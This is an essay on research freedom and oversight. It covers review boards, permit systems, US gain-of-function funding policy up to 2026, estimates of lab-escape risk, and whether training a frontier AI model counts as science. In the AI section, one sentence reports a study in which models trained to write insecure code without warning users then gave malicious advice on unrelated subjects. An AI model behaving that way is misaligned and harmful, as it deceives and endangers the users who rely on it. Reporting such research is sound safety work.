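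Hamburger distinguishes buying from regulating. The government may choose what it pays for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let it fund family planning services on condition that the funded projects did not counsel abortion. But in *Stanford v. Sullivan* (1991), a federal court struck down a grant condition that required researchers to get government approval before discussing preliminary results in public. Hamburger thinks the review requirement is regulation disguised as a purchase, because it covers harmless studies as well as dangerous ones and officials used it to reach research the government was not funding.

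An AAUP report from 2001 replied that nobody has a right to federal money without promising to protect research subjects. John Robertson, who argued that the Constitution protects a right to research, also defended review boards, because a right against interference is not a claim to public funds. These replies support reviewing studies that the government funds, but they do little to justify reviewing a Chicago student who surveys her neighbours at her own expense. They also don't show that a permit system for privately funded pathogen research would be unlawful. Such a system would need an ordinary law, which the government would have to justify by the danger of the research.

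### Delay, cost and inconsistency

Most of Hamburger's figures come from before 2004. A 1998 evaluation for the National Institutes of Health found that 73 per cent of boards approved a quarter or fewer of the proposals as submitted. In 1995, 34 per cent of boards approved none without changes. Many of the changes were small ones to consent forms. In the 1998 evaluation, 55 per cent of board members thought the boards improved the scientific quality of research, compared with 37 per cent of researchers, though both groups had an interest in their answers.

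Estimates of review times ranged from three weeks to 18 months. One professor waited five months for permission to interview an 81-year-old woman who had fought in the 1944 Warsaw uprising, and worried that she would die first. Such cases show that serious delays happen, but not how often. Hamburger admits that the total loss is unknown, partly because nobody can count the studies that researchers never proposed.

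There is better evidence that review boards are inconsistent. In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues reported seeking approval for one observational health study at 43 clinics for American veterans. One site exempted the study, 10 gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. The approvals took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. Local conditions might explain some of the differences, but they can hardly explain why one site exempted a study that another considered too risky to allow.

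Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Censor's Hand* that the system of institutional review boards inevitably does more harm than good. His main worry is that people die when useful research is delayed. Suppose a trial leads to a treatment that saves 2,000 people a year. If review delays the trial, and therefore the treatment, by three months, about 500 people die who would have lived. Nobody blames the board for these deaths because the people who died can't be identified. Pacific Standard's *The Function of—and Need for—Institutional Review Boards*, a review of the book, agrees that the system may be flawed but rejects dismantling it.

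A project in Michigan shows that the worry is realistic. About 100 intensive care units adopted a short checklist for inserting catheters, which mostly reminded doctors to do things like wash their hands. Bloodstream infections fell by as much as two-thirds. In 2007 federal officials decided that the project counted as research and that a board should have reviewed it, and data collection stopped for a time.

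The same arithmetic can favour review when an experiment endangers outsiders. Suppose the three-month delay still causes 500 deaths, but the review lowers by 1 in 10,000 the chance of a pandemic that would kill 20 million people. The review would then prevent an expected 2,000 deaths. Schneider's argument is therefore a reason to spare most studies a long review, but not the few that could start an epidemic.

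Critics also say there was little harm to prevent. Hamburger cites a survey of 2,384 projects in the mid-1970s, in which 3 per cent had harmful effects, most of them trivial or temporary, on a total of 158 subjects. But many boards were already reviewing research by then, and nobody had compared similar studies with and without review. An ethics committee had apparently reviewed the Tuskegee syphilis study, so review does not guarantee that subjects are protected.

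These figures concern research subjects and are very weak evidence about rare disasters. A laboratory with a 5 per cent chance of an escape each year would still have about a one-in-five chance of going 30 years without one. A clean record is much better evidence that interviews are safe, because researchers conduct thousands of them and no single interview can cause mass deaths.

### Interviews and surveys

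The historian Zachary Schrag objects mainly to prior review of conversations. Marginal Revolution's *Do institutional review boards stifle free speech?* (2007) quotes him contrasting the free-speech approach, which relies on lawsuits to deter bad behaviour, with a system in which "all is forbidden unless it is specifically approved".

Schrag asks in *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* whether rules on research should govern fields such as history and political science. Supporters of review often believe that officials wrote the rules partly in response to specific problems in social science. In *Victims in Our Own Minds*, the sociologist Laura Stark (2007) accepts many criticisms of review boards but rejects the claim that the rules were never meant for social scientists. *Response to Comments* quotes her as saying that the protections were "intended to regulate social and behavioral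 researchers" from the start. Even if she is right about the history, officials may have been wrong to want the rules to cover interviews.

There is little evidence that survey questions harm people. In a 1979 study that Hamburger cites, 270 heads of sociology departments and review boards reported whether they knew, even by rumour, of anyone harmed by survey questions. Five each knew of one serious case, none involving physical injury. Yet a quarter of the board heads said they had refused permission for a survey because its questions were sensitive.

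Some boards have also objected to what researchers might find. Honeycutt and Weiss, in *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed*, say that boards' decisions are often biased against particular viewpoints. The psychologist Stephen Ceci and colleagues tested for such bias in 1985 by sending 157 university boards invented proposals to study discrimination in hiring. Some proposals were about race or sex, and others were about less controversial traits such as height and weight. Boards were about twice as likely to reject the proposals about race or sex, even when these treated subjects in the same way as the others. They often cited the political impact of the findings, although federal rules told them to ignore effects on public policy. The study is evidence of censorship in the ordinary sense, but it is only tentative evidence about boards today because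 it is four decades old and the proposals were invented.

In 2017 federal agencies revised the Common Rule, and most institutions had to comply from January 2019. Oral history, journalism, biography and historical scholarship no longer count as research under the rule if they focus on the particular people they describe. The revision also exempted more surveys, interviews and harmless experiments on adults' behaviour, though for some of these a board must still check how researchers will protect private information. Many low-risk studies no longer need annual review.

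This helps with one of Hamburger's examples, a history student who writes to women about their part in a 1964 voting rights campaign. She needed a board to approve her questions under the old rule, but probably doesn't under the new one. If a sociologist asks the same women the same questions to develop a general theory of protest, however, her work still counts as research, and someone may have to confirm that it is exempt. The rule therefore still depends on whether a person hopes to generalise, which is what Hamburger complained about.

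Marginal Revolution's *Institutional Review Boards Should be Curtailed* (2022) presents proposals by Chertman, a critic who thinks earlier attempts to streamline the boards had little success. Among other changes, he suggests removing social science from their control altogether. This may go too far, because an interview can reveal that someone has committed a crime or belongs to a banned political party, and a careless researcher could get that person arrested. A rule about storing names securely would address the danger without requiring anyone to approve the questions.

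### When a lawsuit comes too late

Hamburger would let people injured by research sue for negligence, as they can sue journalists and doctors, and would let the government weigh risks when it decides what to fund. James Weinstein replied in a 2007 article on review boards and the Constitution that most of the rules address conduct towards people. If he is right, much of a board's work is closer to building inspection than to censorship.

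Whether lawsuits are an adequate substitute for prior review depends on the harm. They may be enough for a rude interview, but money does not restore a dead subject. Someone outside the study who catches an unusual strain of flu may never find out that it came from a laboratory, or be able to prove it. Researchers may also be unable to pay. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an outbreak that would cost $100 billion. The expected damage is $10 million. If the laboratory has $50 million in assets, its expected loss in court is at most $5,000. The threat of a lawsuit then gives it hardly any reason to spend money on safety, even if courts work perfectly.

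Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would want to inspect the laboratory. But an insurer that refuses to cover an experiment until it has seen the containment plan is reviewing the research in advance, and less openly than a public board would.

Hamburger accepts that the First Amendment does not stop the government from licensing dangerous activities, as long as the licence does not target researchers or speech. A containment rule that binds vaccine manufacturers as well as researchers would meet this condition, but he would presumably object to a permit required only for "research" on a virus.

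Chen, a law professor in Taiwan, also looks for a middle position. He regards the federal rule as an unconstitutional prior restraint because it gives boards too much discretion over content. He would narrow their power and then apply the requirement to all researchers, however they are funded. This makes more sense than the present rule, under which a harmless survey can be subject to review while a company with no federal grant can run a dangerous experiment without it. But the narrowing has to come first, because extending a vague power to private researchers would spread the problem.

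### Questions, conversations and physical hazards

Much of the disagreement arises because the same board may object to a research question for the answer it might produce, to an interview for its effect on the person interviewed, or to an injection for the illness it could cause.

The charge of censorship is strongest when a board judges whether a question is acceptable or a conclusion would be welcome. Ceci's boards did this when they turned down proposals for political reasons. So did a board at the University of Illinois, in a case Hamburger describes. A creative writing teacher had written an essay about his class, including a student whose work suggested he had taken part in a murder. The board accused the teacher of bad research practices for not getting the students' permission, and its chair threatened to prevent publication. The board backed down after the teacher's colleagues defended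 him. If the essay invaded someone's privacy, a court could have dealt with that under the law that applies to every other writer.

Prior approval seems excessive for most interviews with adults, because they can usually refuse to answer or walk away. People deserve more protection when a researcher deceives them, interviews them in prison or collects dangerous secrets, because they either don't know what is happening or can't easily refuse. Even then, a board should judge how the researcher treats people, not whether the topic is too controversial.

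The charge of censorship is weak when a board reviews a physical hazard. Few people think a government censors engineers by requiring a licence for a nuclear reactor, although the engineers will learn something by running it. People near a laboratory also can't walk away from an escaped virus as they could from an interview. The board would not be judging the discovery, although requiring a permit might delay or prevent it, which is a real drawback.

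A board with this power could still misuse it. An official who dislikes a line of research could keep asking for more safety data until the researchers gave up. An experiment's danger therefore justifies review, but not every kind of review a government might set up.

### Safeguards for a permit system

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a state law that required a licence to show a film. It held that such a system needed safeguards. The censor had to decide quickly and go to court to stop a film, and had to prove there that the law did not protect it. A permit system for dangerous experiments need not copy all of this. Scientists usually know more than officials about their own laboratory, so it is reasonable to make them supply the evidence of safety. But they need some of the same protection against arbitrary refusal:

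- The law should state which materials and procedures need a permit, and what level of risk or containment is acceptable. Federal guidance that Hamburger quotes says that boards' judgements often depend on "prevailing community standards and subjective determinations", so different boards may judge the same risk differently. A scientist can't plan an experiment around a standard like that.
- The board should have a deadline. For a low-risk study, silence after, say, 30 days could count as approval. It should not count as approval for a dangerous virus, since an overworked board would then put the public at risk. The applicant should instead be able to take the delay to a higher body that can order a decision.
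- The board should give written reasons for refusing a permit or imposing conditions. The Common Rule already requires reasons when a board rejects a study, and lets the researcher respond. But *Opening Closed Doors* (2021) finds little transparency about how boards work and what they decide. A permit board should also publish its reasons, leaving out details that would help someone misuse the work.
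- Someone independent should hear appeals. Under the Common Rule, a university's officials can stop a study that its board has approved, but they can't approve one that the board has rejected. *Falling Short of Fundamental Fairness* argues that giving boards such broad discretion without basic procedural protections denies researchers due process. An appeal body should also hear from people at risk, who may have good reason to think that a permit was too lenient.
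- The board should have no veto over conclusions. It may require a stronger door or a weaker strain of virus, but it should not refuse a permit because the results might embarrass someone, or make a permit depend on its approval of the final article.

The last safeguard also matters after a scientist has broken the rules. Hamburger mentions researchers at George Washington University who did experiments related to human cloning before they had approval. When the board found out, it made them withdraw a summary of their findings. Someone who runs a hazardous experiment without a permit deserves a penalty, perhaps a fine or the loss of the right to do such work. Suppressing the results may deter others, but it cannot undo a risk people have already faced, and it can keep them from finding out how great the risk was.

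## Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

The United States has no general permit system for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. The federal government has argued about these experiments since 2011 and has controlled them mostly by deciding which ones to fund.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* applies the term to any genetic mutation that does this, so the term covers harmless work such as making bacteria produce insulin. People disagree about a much smaller set of experiments, in which a virus or bacterium might become deadlier, spread more easily or overcome a vaccine.

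### The ferret experiments and the first pauses

Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, created H5N1 bird flu strains that spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. The teams wanted to know whether it could start spreading that way and which mutations would be warning signs.

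In March 2012, the US advisory board dropped its objection to full publication, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's revised paper but only 12–6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export that needed a licence, and he applied for one under protest. Publishing the papers did not settle whether anyone should do more experiments of this kind.

The flu researchers' moratorium began in January 2012 and was planned for 60 days, but lasted about a year. Yandell writes in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the researchers stopped voluntarily to give the community time. They ended the moratorium themselves, saying that some countries had settled the conditions for the work. As with the pause before Asilomar, the people who wanted to do the experiments decided when it was safe to resume.

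The US government paused funding for some of this research in October 2014, after accidents at its own laboratories. That summer, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) revealed that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and that it had sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects, 10 of which had received exceptions.

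### The policies of 2017 and 2024

The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and added another stage of review, as The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported. A health department panel would examine proposals likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen. To get funding, researchers had to show, among other things, that no feasible, equally effective method could answer the same question at less risk.

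The funding agency decided which proposals the panel saw. The magazine Reason (2025) reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. It may have reviewed so few because few proposals were dangerous enough to need review, or because the agency was reluctant to refer its own projects. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that the American system, though imperfect, was arguably the most rigorous in the world. But even a rigorous review does little good if risky proposals never reach the panel.

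The covid-19 pandemic made the issue more urgent, because some people believe the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, while others think the evidence points to animals. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that the policy would have sent more studies to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal. It did not directly regulate privately funded research (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024), but it said that institutions receiving federal money for the life sciences should oversee their privately funded work in a similar way. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health quotes a newspaper article calling for Congress to apply the policy "regardless of funding source".

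The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), President Trump signed an executive order the day before directing officials to revise or replace it. The order also called for ending federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and for suspending such funding in the United States until a new policy was ready. In June the NIH extended its own restrictions to projects it supported in ways other than funding, the University of Maine told its researchers.

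### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The new policy, which the United States Government (2026) dated 20 July and released on 28 July, bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home and abroad. An experiment has to meet two conditions to fall under the ban. It must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
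- disrupting immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent

The work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system cannot function properly.

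The seven outcomes alone would include a lot of ordinary microbiology, such as studies of how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Whether the policy covers an experiment therefore depends almost entirely on the condition about societal consequences. The policy gives examples of these consequences, but no threshold for infections, deaths or economic losses, and no figure for a "substantial risk".

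The 2026 policy applies to any biological agent, while earlier policies relied more on lists of pathogens. The broader scope makes sense because a list can miss the next dangerous agent. If a federally funded team got an unexpected result like that of the Australian mousepox researchers, and the work might now meet the policy's definition, the team would have to stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

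The policy counts an "information hazard" among the possible societal consequences, so the ban addresses more than the risk of viruses escaping. If an experiment falls under the ban only because somebody might misuse the results, the government is refusing to fund knowledge because of what people might do with it. On Ram's view, that refusal calls for closer scrutiny than a containment rule does.

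Research that could lead to one of the seven outcomes, and to serious consequences, can still receive federal money after independent review. The researcher and a committee at her institution must assess the risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. A single federal review body then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, within 90 days if practicable. Each year, this body can also check up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that the rules did not apply to their work.

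These checks address part of the problem with the 2017 panel, because the agency is no longer the only one looking for risky proposals. But federal agencies set up the review body and officials can serve on it, so it is independent of the researchers but not of the government. The body must publish annual reports on its recommendations. The policy gives researchers no way to appeal a rejection.

The reviewers' task is to make sure that an experiment does not meet the definition of dangerous research, if necessary after the team has changed it. They are not supposed to decide that a dangerous experiment is worth the danger. According to a footnote, however, some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, and people should weigh this benefit against the possible harm. A researcher could perhaps argue that a large enough benefit takes her work outside the ban, but the policy does not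 make clear whether she would be right.

Another footnote places creating mirror organisms under the first outcome, making an agent more harmful. The scientists' call for restraint thus became a limit on federal funding. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the limit. Other scientists are less sure that a ban is right at this stage, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

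The ban exempts purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign person or institution "of concern" takes part. The ban applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Designing an agent on a computer is close to thinking, but the design can still help somebody else make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor the use of AI in biology. The month before, AI executives had called for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would apply when a design becomes a physical thing.

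The policy's opening page says that some research should not take place "in any circumstance", but according to its first footnote, stopping all such research would require further legislation. Universities that receive federal money for the life sciences must report dangerous privately funded work every year, and the policy strongly encourages them to prevent it. Institutions without federal money have no such duty, but the policy encourages them to adopt equivalent oversight, and failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for federal funds.

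### Scientists' objections and the guidance so far

The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM (2026), supports strong oversight but objects that the definitions are broad, the difference between "dangerous" and "potentially dangerous" research is unclear, and the penalties are high. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years, even if the violation was failing to recognise that an experiment had unexpectedly become dangerous. Cautious scientists may therefore avoid work that reviewers would have approved.

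The projects that the NIH suspended in 2025 suggest that restrictions on dangerous pathogen research can also stop work that poses little pandemic risk. 虎嗅网 reports that about half of the 40 projects were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and that the NIH also stopped some antibody studies. The risk of a sudden pandemic is a poor reason to stop work on a disease like tuberculosis. An accident could still harm people, particularly if the strain were drug-resistant, but ordinary containment rules seem a better way to reduce that risk.

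Reardon (2026) reports in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that even Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks officials could apply the policy too permissively or too restrictively. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes its purpose is to "put a chill" on infectious disease research generally. In *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training, and that prohibiting research on detecting and treating disease is itself a risk.

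Another critic, the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran, asks in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026) what gap a new oversight committee would fill. One answer is that the old panel reviewed very few experiments. That supports independent review of risky proposals, but doesn't by itself justify refusing to fund a whole class of them.

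Some of the vagueness may disappear when agencies explain how they will apply the policy. They have 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to do so and 90 days to set up the review body. By early October, NIH had not published detailed guidance. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, a web page on the current rules, states that the projects NIH had identified as potentially dangerous remain paused until the agency sets its own requirements. On 19 August, NIH published a draft biosafety policy and invited comments until 19 October. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the draft would replace the guidelines that followed Asilomar and cover all biohazards, with less red tape for low-risk work.

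### How likely an escape is

In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a physician who works on biosecurity, estimated the danger of experiments like Fouchier's in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. Their calculation has four steps:

1. American high-containment laboratories working with dangerous agents had reported 4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent a year for each laboratory.
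2. If a worker caught a flu virus that spread easily between people, the chance of a global outbreak would be between 5 and 60 per cent.
3. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent that a laboratory starts a pandemic in a given year.
4. Multiplying again by the possible number of deaths gives between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

The low estimate corresponds to a 1 in 10,000 chance of 20 million deaths, and the high one to a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1.4 billion. Even the low estimate, 2,000 expected deaths, is far above the 120 that worried Kent about the collider at Brookhaven. His figure was also an upper limit for a disaster that may be physically impossible, whereas laboratory infections do happen.

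In his 2015 reply, *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier estimated that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to other people less than once every 33 billion years. If such an infection killed 1.4 billion people, the expected toll would be about 0.04 deaths a year. His probability is more than three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate.

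Most of the gap comes from the choice of laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby used an average for many American laboratories, while Fouchier considered his own, which had stricter containment and specially trained staff. He also objected that none of the infections in the American figures involved a virus. His workers were vaccinated against H5N1, could take antiviral drugs and would go into quarantine after an exposure. He reduced the probability for each of these precautions.

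The two sides also disagree about how dangerous the virus would be in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest figure assumes that it would keep the death rate seen in known human cases of H5N1. Ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air did not die of it, and nobody knows whether a virus that spreads between ferrets would spread as easily between people. If the virus is less deadly or less contagious in people, an escape could do much less harm, but that can't account for most of the difference between the two sides' estimates of how likely an escape is.

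Fouchier is right that an average can misrepresent an unusually careful laboratory. But multiplying the effects of several precautions assumes that they rarely fail together. Quarantine and antiviral drugs both depend on a worker knowing she has been exposed, which she may not realize. Researchers at a Beijing institute caught SARS in 2004 after working with virus they believed was inactivated. The outbreak infected nine people, including a nurse who treated one of the researchers and that researcher's mother, who died. Similarly, the H5N1 that the CDC shipped by mistake was in a sample that was supposed to contain a milder virus.

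Ord and colleagues' formula accounts for the chance that a safety argument is flawed. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's calculation is badly wrong, and the true risk in that case is 1 in 10,000 a year, the possibility of a mistake adds a risk of 1 in 10 million a year. That is about 3,300 times his own estimate. If a pandemic would kill 20 million people, this comes to 2 expected deaths a year, or 200 if the chance of a serious mistake is 1 in 10. For an excellent laboratory, a figure between 2 and 200 seems more believable than either 0.04 or 2,000, but it depends on a guess about how far to trust the calculation.

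### What the experiments are good for

The higher the estimated risk, the larger the benefit has to be. Suppose that natural flu pandemics have a 2 per cent chance each year of killing 20 million people, or 400,000 expected deaths a year. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, a laboratory would have to prevent 0.5 per cent of those deaths each year just to save as many people as it could be expected to kill. Fouchier's estimate of the risk is so low that almost any benefit would be enough.

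Defenders of the ferret experiments say the results help public health officials recognise dangerous strains in birds and decide which vaccines to prepare. The experiments also gave evidence against the view that H5N1 could never spread through the air between mammals. This mattered because a government that wrongly believed it was safe might not prepare.

Lipsitch and Alison Galvani, in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), doubt that the practical benefits are large. The same mutation can have different effects in different strains, so a list of mutations from one laboratory virus may mislead people monitoring wild viruses. Officials also sample only a small fraction of the viruses in birds, often too late to prevent an outbreak. Manufacturers can make flu vaccines without first creating a more dangerous virus.

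In "Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens" (2014), Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani calculate that ten laboratories working for ten years at the American rate of laboratory-acquired infections would have nearly a 20 per cent chance of at least one infection. If such an infection had at least a 10 per cent chance of spreading widely, the programme would carry a risk of about 2 per cent of starting a pandemic. They assess such research against the Nuremberg Code, which allows an experiment on people only if other methods can't provide the results. The Code protects subjects, but it would be odd to require researchers to look for safer methods for the sake of a volunteer who has agreed to the risk and not for the sake of neighbours who haven't.

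Their alternatives include studying single viral proteins that can't cause an infection, comparing the genetic sequences of existing strains, and developing vaccines that work against many kinds of flu. Some of these would only partly answer the ferret question. Studying a protein can show whether a mutation helps a virus attach to human cells, for example, but not whether the whole virus will pass from one animal to another.

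Whether a safer method could replace a dangerous experiment therefore depends on how we describe the research question. There may be no substitute for the experiment if the question is whether H5N1 can spread through the air between mammals, but there are many if it is how to save people from a flu pandemic. The 2017 policy's test covered alternative methods for answering "the same question", so a researcher could pass it by asking a narrow one. It would be better to ask what the answer is for, and to count only the lives it would save beyond those that safer work would save.

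Michael Selgelid wrote *Gain-of-Function Research: Ethical Analysis* (2016) for the government's review during the funding pause. He thinks research is more acceptable if no less risky alternative would bring comparable benefits. He also considers who benefits, whether the benefits are in proportion to the risks, and whether the people in charge can manage the danger. He treats these as matters of degree, and an experiment can do well on one and badly on another.

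The 2026 policy denies federal money to any experiment that meets its definition, whether or not there is a safer way to learn the same thing. Officials therefore don't have to rely on researchers' claims that there is no alternative. But the ban may stop the rare experiment that has no alternative and would save many lives. The policy provides a 30-day review for potentially dangerous research in an emergency, but it contains no stated emergency exception to the ban.

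### Whether refusing money restricts a freedom

A virologist who loses a federal grant is still free to look for another funder. But if the NIH pays for nearly all the work in her field, and no foundation will pay for a high-containment laboratory, losing the grant ends her project about as surely as a ban would. She still has no right to the money, since no funder has to pay for an experiment merely because nobody else will. But the government's decision matters more in such a field, and it should have better reasons for refusing than a small foundation needs. Danger to the public is a good reason. The government should not refuse because it dislikes what she might find, since the only major funder could then keep everyone from finding it.

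A funding rule looks more like interference when it reaches beyond the project being funded. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a law that funded groups to fight AIDS only if they adopted a policy opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the condition for some of the groups because the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use it to control what recipients say elsewhere.

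Refusing to fund a dangerous experiment is on the permitted side of this line. The duty to report privately funded experiments reaches further, but it concerns a physical danger and doesn't stop the work. The warning to institutions that take no federal money is closer to ordinary regulation, because they may lose a future grant over work the government didn't pay for. Since the case was about speech, it doesn't show that such pressure on experiments is unlawful, but it suggests that a government that wants to control private experiments should do so openly, by law.

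### Whether danger or the source of money should decide

An escaped virus does the same harm whether a government or a private foundation paid for the experiment, so the source of the money doesn't affect whether an experiment is too dangerous to do. If an experiment is safe enough to do, its danger is not a reason to deny it public money, though there may be better ways to spend the money.

Putting conditions on public funding does not always reduce the danger. Suppose ten publicly funded laboratories each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic, for a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000. If the government withdraws its money, eight might stop the work while the other two find private funding but cut back on containment, which raises the risk from each to 1 in 2,000. The combined risk would still be about 1 in 1,000, and officials would know less about what the two laboratories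 were doing.

The arguments for funding conditions are mainly practical. A president can impose them without waiting for Congress, and agencies already read researchers' plans and can withhold payment. The public may also reasonably refuse to pay for research that endangers it, even when it can't prevent all such research. These are good reasons to start with funding conditions, but they don't justify relying on them alone.

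Some laws already apply regardless of who funds the research. In Britain, anyone who wants to work with the more dangerous classes of genetically modified organisms needs consent from the safety regulator. German law on modified crops also binds both researchers and companies. The United States largely lacks binding rules, and the main exception is a federal programme that controls who may possess, use and transfer listed pathogens and toxins. The Congressional Research Service notes that private research is otherwise generally outside federal policy.

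The U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which a Senate committee advanced in September 2025, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board to review proposals for federal funding. The bill would not close this gap, because the board would not review research that companies fund themselves.

A law that applied to everyone would need clearer terms than the 2026 policy. A scientist who misjudges a "substantial risk" may lose her grants under the policy, but she could go to prison under a criminal law. Like any permit system, the law would need clear limits, stated reasons for decisions and a way to appeal. It should also require a search for safer alternatives and let a review body extend the permit requirement to new kinds of experiment.

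Such a law would also have to deal with commercial secrecy. Universities report dangerous private research to a funding agency, which treats the reports as proprietary business information where appropriate. Officials may then know about an experiment while the people living near it do not.

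## Whether training a frontier AI model is science or product engineering

A virologist who makes a new flu strain is clearly running an experiment. Training a frontier model, an AI model at or near the highest level of general ability at the time, is harder to classify because the company both learns things nobody knew before and makes something to sell. If the work is science, the company can claim freedom of research for it, which car makers and drug manufacturers rarely do for their production lines.

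### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. A training run is the computation that sets or changes these numbers. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides the usual development cycle into three stages:

1. In planning, researchers choose a design, a training method and the data, and try out their choices.
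2. In pre-training, a program runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next piece of text with the real one, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. After trillions of these predictions the developer has a base model.
3. In post-training, developers improve the base model with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program reinforces whatever scored well. For some tasks the model uses software tools.

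Some of what researchers learn concerns scale. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

DeepMind trained its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion adjustable numbers, on 300 billion pieces of text. Its estimated loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 1.99. A model a quarter of that size trained on 1.4 trillion pieces of text needs roughly the same amount of computing, but its estimated loss is about 1.94. DeepMind trained this smaller model, called Chinchilla, and it did better than Gopher on most tests.

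Researchers also find abilities and faults that nobody planned. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and some of them then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Other experiments investigate how models work. OpenAI trained small models with most of their weights forced to zero, which made their computations easier to disentangle.

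But a training run is also manufacturing. The developer ends up with a file of numbers that it can copy cheaply, and it sells access to the resulting model. DeepMind learned something general about prediction from the Chinchilla finding, but it also learned how to get a better model from the same amount of computation.

### What the investigators are trying to do

One way to classify the work is by the investigators' aims, an idea Kitcher examines in "The Myth of Purity", the seventh chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy*. He imagines an embryologist who wants to understand how cells specialise, an animal breeder who wants a better pig, and a chain of researchers between them who have both aims in different proportions. The two ends are easy to classify, but he finds no sharp boundary between them.

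A frontier developer probably employs people whose aims range from scientific to commercial. A researcher may want to know whether a model's error will keep falling as scaling laws predict, while her manager wants a better coding assistant before a rival sells one. The company pays for the training run and decides which models to build, so its aim probably explains more about the run than hers does. If runs are classified by aim, the largest look mainly like engineering. The weakness of this test is that outsiders can't observe aims, and a company can describe its own however it likes.

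Kitcher adds that sincere curiosity isn't enough to make research pure. A chemist may study a molecule only because it fascinates him, but if a little inquiry would show him that others are likely to put his results to morally serious uses, he is at least deceiving himself when he calls his work pure. A researcher has to justify ignoring the practical consequences, so the label of purity "has to be earned". Theoretical physicists who study the ultimate constituents of matter can perhaps earn it, because any applications are remote. Someone who trains a frontier model can't, because her employer has already announced what it will sell. A student who trains a tiny model to see how it adds two numbers has a much better case.

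Kitcher's argument implies that a developer can't avoid moral questions about a training run by calling it pure science, because someone has to answer those questions before the label applies. He doesn't claim that impure research is bad, and he leaves open whether it deserves freedom.

In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the political scientist Donald Stokes asks separately whether research seeks fundamental understanding and whether it considers use, instead of placing it on a line between pure and applied. The physicist Niels Bohr sought understanding without considering use, and Thomas Edison sought useful inventions without much interest in the underlying science. Louis Pasteur wanted both to understand microbes and to prevent disease and spoilage. The philosopher Philip Kitcher agrees with Stokes that the two motives are compatible.

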